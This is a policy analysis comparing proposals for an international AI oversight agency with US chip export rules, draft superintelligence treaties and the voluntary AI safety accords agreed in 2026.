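Palacio agrees that AI depends on chips, land, electricity and water, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Afina and Lewis are right about existing models, and Miotti is right about the factories and data centres that developers need to build the next ones. Miotti concedes that within a few years, better algorithms and more efficient chips could make the necessary resources too small to monitor. Uranium doesn't have this problem, because physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb. DiCarlo's agency would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and would eventually be trying to inspect ordinary businesses.

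### What the American chip rule reveals

The United States has tried to control who gets advanced chips since 2022, and its experience is the best practical test of DiCarlo's question. For most of that time, the controls did not cover renting out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that such rentals were exempt, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could therefore legally use them over the internet, in a data centre in another country. Even if American officials had known where every chip was, they might not have known who was using it.

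By January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had begun to close the loophole with a rule requiring certain applicants for export licences to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

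Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

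"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. They would need about four years, running nonstop at full speed on 16-bit numbers, to perform 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in the Convergence registry. The limit therefore seems strict for a single data centre, but a company that rented just under the limit at each of ten could do the same work in about five months. Under the rule, data centres count as one if they are networked to share work as a unified whole. This will be harder to apply if the ten have different owners who don't know that the company is also renting from the others.

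The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer that hides its Chinese parent behind a shell company may still get chips. Officials also aren't sure where all the chips are. The rule tightens controls on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on.

The rule is also limited for DiCarlo's purposes because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters, which makes sense if the aim is to hold back China, and not on what the customer is doing. The same chips can train a more powerful model or answer questions for people using an old one, and an American company training a model recklessly would need no licence under this provision. An international inspector would have to know where the chips are, who is using them and what for. Satellites and sales records help to locate the chips, and a data centre's customer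 records help to identify the users. Finding out what the chips are used for requires access to the data centre or reliable records of the work they have done, so the operator has to cooperate or the government has to force it to.

The rule does show that withholding chips can serve as a penalty without the Security Council's approval. The United States can set conditions for data centres worldwide because their operators want American technology, and nobody can veto its decision. An AI agency whose members included the main suppliers could threaten to cut off a country that broke the accord. This threat would be serious for most countries but weaker against China, which makes its own chips. It would work against the United States only if Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to stop supplying their most powerful ally.

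## How do his proposals compare with other plans and with what governments have agreed?

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would depend on the Security Council for its serious penalties, but several published plans try to avoid that dependence. Positions in the wider debate range from letting AI companies regulate themselves to banning superintelligence outright, and DiCarlo's is in the middle. He still wants the cures and discoveries he once hoped to get from OSTOK, so he would allow AGI, but only within enforceable limits.

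The White House takes a mostly hands-off approach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its September terms for AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By contrast, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The most detailed text for such a ban is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

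Three other plans are closer to DiCarlo's. Four years before DiCarlo's book, the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman proposed an IAEA-style International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021). *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as aviation and shipping bodies set standards for governments to apply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty under which training above a set amount of compute would bring in auditors, who could pause the project if the risk was unacceptable.

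| Plan | What it restricts | Whom it supervises | How it checks compliance | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCarlo | Work that goes "too far too fast" | Groups, agencies, companies and countries | Developers register and act openly | Punishment, or a halt to the project |
| Chesterman | Autonomous weapons without human control; AI that may be impossible to control or contain | Countries | Traceable systems, shared information, forensic work | Countries enforce the rules; the Security Council may act in an emergency |
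| Trager and colleagues | Civilian AI that falls short of minimum standards | Countries, which supervise their companies | Certification of each country's regulation | Trade restrictions |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Risky training above a compute threshold | Developers | Audits of models, security and management | AI safety institutes pause the work |
| If Anyone Builds It | Superintelligence, and all training above 10²⁴ operations | Countries and everyone in them | Advance reports, monitored chips, inspections | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |

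### Where to set the limit

How much DiCarlo differs from people who want a ban depends on the compute limit, which he doesn't specify in his interviews. His oversight body would leave most developers alone if the limit were high, but his accord would work almost like a prohibition if it were low.

The If Anyone Builds It draft sets a low limit on training runs. Developers could freely do runs below 10²² operations. They would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before starting, hand over the training code and let the agency look at the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, although the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model using more than 10²³ operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,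 where Yudkowsky works, has the same limits.

The ban would therefore start at a hundredth of the compute that triggers the main registration rule in the Convergence proposal. It would outlaw many models that DiCarlo's colleagues would not ask a company to register. He might like one exception, which would let two thirds of the agency's council permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. These resemble the narrow tools he calls "AGI angels".

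These thresholds have no precise scientific basis. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed thresholds for international regulation ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The lowest comes from Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The If Anyone Builds It draft describes its figures as guesses.

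Plans differ on who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need to show a model is dangerous before they stop it, and he wants tests convincing enough to do that. An example would be a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to provide positive evidence that the model is safe.

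DiCarlo's argument from uncertainty supports Miotti and Wasil's plan. Nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A rule that required proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban until the science improved. This puts DiCarlo's reasoning closer to Miotti's position than his hopes for AGI would suggest.

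Miotti and Wasil have elsewhere proposed letting a single multinational consortium build the models that are too risky for anyone else to build. This would suit DiCarlo's aims, because a shared laboratory could pursue the medical discoveries he wants and joint ownership would give countries less reason to race. But countries would have to agree on who controlled the laboratory, which could be as hard as agreeing on his accord.

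### Who would check

Chesterman objects to DiCarlo's registry because AI is so widespread that a register could end up listing practically every computer program. Compute thresholds like those in the Convergence proposal largely solve this problem. Chesterman's nuclear precedent is more worrying. When the IAEA's members considered an international database of nuclear materials, some governments resisted because they feared exposing commercial information or being blamed if terrorists used their material. The agency instead encouraged countries to keep national registers. Governments may also be unwilling to share a list of their most valuable AI projects.

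Chesterman instead proposes making AI systems traceable, much as transponders make aircraft identifiable. Governments would prevent anyone from deploying a system that investigators could not trace to a legally responsible owner, operator or manufacturer. This would help after an accident, but like registration at release, it would come too late for DiCarlo's purposes.

The plan by Trager and colleagues deals better with secrecy. National regulators would inspect companies, and the international organisation would judge only whether each country's regulation was good enough. American developers would not have to show their models to Chinese inspectors, or Chinese developers to American ones. But each government would supervise companies it wants to succeed. The plan also excludes military AI, because they think governments can agree on civilian rules sooner. They are probably right, but DiCarlo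 thinks defence agencies are in the race too, and a company could move a project under military control to avoid the inspectors.

The If Anyone Builds It draft focuses mainly on chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is about one forty-seventh of the total that counts as "significant" under the American chip rule.

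The arithmetic shows how well the limits on chips and training fit together. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at full speed on 16-bit numbers perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size would need:

- about a week to reach 10²² operations, when reporting becomes compulsory;
- about ten weeks to reach 10²³, the limit for further training on an existing model;
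- about two years to reach 10²⁴, the limit for any training run.

Someone with a small secret cluster would therefore struggle to train a large new model, but could feasibly improve an existing one illegally. The commentary on *Article V* of the draft accepts that monitoring declared chips may not reveal a secret project, and also relies on intelligence gathering and surprise inspections, both of which DiCarlo's agency would need.

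### Penalties that nobody can veto

The draft treaty offers a useful alternative to the veto by letting a majority of its agency's executive council approve an inspection of a suspicious site. The council's 15 members would be the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries, each with one vote. The United States and China would both have seats, but neither could block an inspection by itself.

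The draft also settles matters that DiCarlo leaves open. Members would fund the agency on a scale based on their UN contributions. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change a compute limit for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Countries could appeal if the agency took too long to review a training run.

The draft goes furthest on punishment. Under *Article XII*, a member with "credible evidence" that someone was breaking the treaty to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centre. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not take territory.

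This covers most of what DiCarlo's remark about military force left out, but it remains very dangerous. The council would review an attack only afterwards, so the attacking country would judge its own evidence. Members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a nuclear-armed country that had never joined.

Trager and colleagues rely on trade instead. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop selling those countries chips. Governments are often slow to impose sanctions because each hopes the others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that the organisation should eventually certify a country only if its laws already contain the penalties. The penalties would then apply to a violator unless governments acted together to stop them.

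This is the cleverest enforcement idea in any of the plans, and it needs no UN vote. But so many businesses now use AI that the import ban could cover most of what a country sells, and few governments would stop trading with the United States. The chip restrictions are more promising for DiCarlo because they could stop a project before it is finished.

Under *Article VI* of the draft treaty, only members could buy AI chips and the equipment to make them, which would reward countries for joining. The commentary recommends tighter limits on the equipment, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT is a good reason to include the same limits in DiCarlo's accord.

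The scheme needs the main chip suppliers and AI powers to join. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI envisage a coalition led by the United States and China. That is sensible, but it assumes the two governments have already resolved their biggest disagreement.

### One agency or several?

Some researchers think a single AI agency is the wrong goal. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Climate policy already works this way, with separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and alliances of cities. For AI, different groups of countries could start work on different problems without waiting for a treaty.

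In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil proposes that existing UN bodies handle AI in their own fields. He points out that the major powers agree the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful but do not agree on AI's long-term risks, so members of a new agency might not agree on what it should prevent. They split even over a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, with India and Russia voting against it and China abstaining.

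Klein and Patrick admit that a regime complex can be incoherent, leave gaps and let countries choose whichever forum suits them. DiCarlo was not responding to their paper, but his demand that rules fit together from the local to the international level addresses the same problems. If several institutions share responsibility for AI and none of them can stop a training run, a reckless developer can continue while they argue about which of them should act.

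But rules can be consistent without one agency writing them all. Klein and Patrick identify four tasks: understanding the science, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. Only the last needs a body with the powers DiCarlo wants. An agency limited to finding and stopping dangerous AI training would also partly answer Nabil's objection, which is mainly to a broad agency without a specific mandate. DiCarlo would do better to propose this than a body that oversees AI in general.

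### What DiCarlo adds

In his interviews, DiCarlo offers less detail on institutional design than any of these plans. The draft treaty covers most of what he leaves out, and Trager and colleagues handle trade penalties and commercial secrets better. His idea of an IAEA for AI was also familiar before his book came out. Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed one in 2023, according to Klein and Patrick, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed it.

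DiCarlo contributes mainly to public education and the ethical argument. The treaty drafts are for governments, and few voters will read their technical articles, such as one on clusters of 16 chips. DiCarlo addresses voters and argues that they should have a say. Governments will need their support to accept inspections and forgo profits. Others are now doing similar work. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

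DiCarlo cites Yudkowsky when he suggests that military force might be necessary, which is some evidence of influence on that point. The other similarities don't show that he borrowed from these plans or that their authors borrowed from him.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on a timetable. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's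 xAI, are each to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

The agreement comes closest to what DiCarlo wants in its use of auditors, who could discover from inside a company that it had understated the size of a training run. But each company will hire its own auditor, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Auditors also cannot order a shutdown if they find something alarming. The agreement covers only American companies, so it does not address the fear of China that DiCarlo thinks drives the race.

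Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. If it did so, the United States would have some of the national regulation that Trager and colleagues want an international organisation to certify.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, is international but no more binding. Canada, DiCarlo's own country, signed it, along with France, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories accept that frontier AI's risks are global and that no country, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone (Government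 of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), and DiCarlo would agree.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The pledges set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The shutdown promise sounds like the power to "pull the plug" that DiCarlo proposes, but the company would decide when to shut a system down. The alerts could help governments learn from accidents, but they are no substitute for the registry he proposes. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, which is also DiCarlo's complaint about the UN.

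Political leaders have called for more AI oversight than they have agreed to. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

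Guterres's request is the closest of these to DiCarlo's accord, because it is global and the companies would not choose their supervisor. But Guterres cannot make the United States or China accept it. He first supported an IAEA for AI in 2023, and more than three years later governments still had not created one. They took about four years to create the original IAEA after Eisenhower's speech, so one year is ambitious. DiCarlo might still consider it slow, because he takes seriously a forecast of AGI by 2028.
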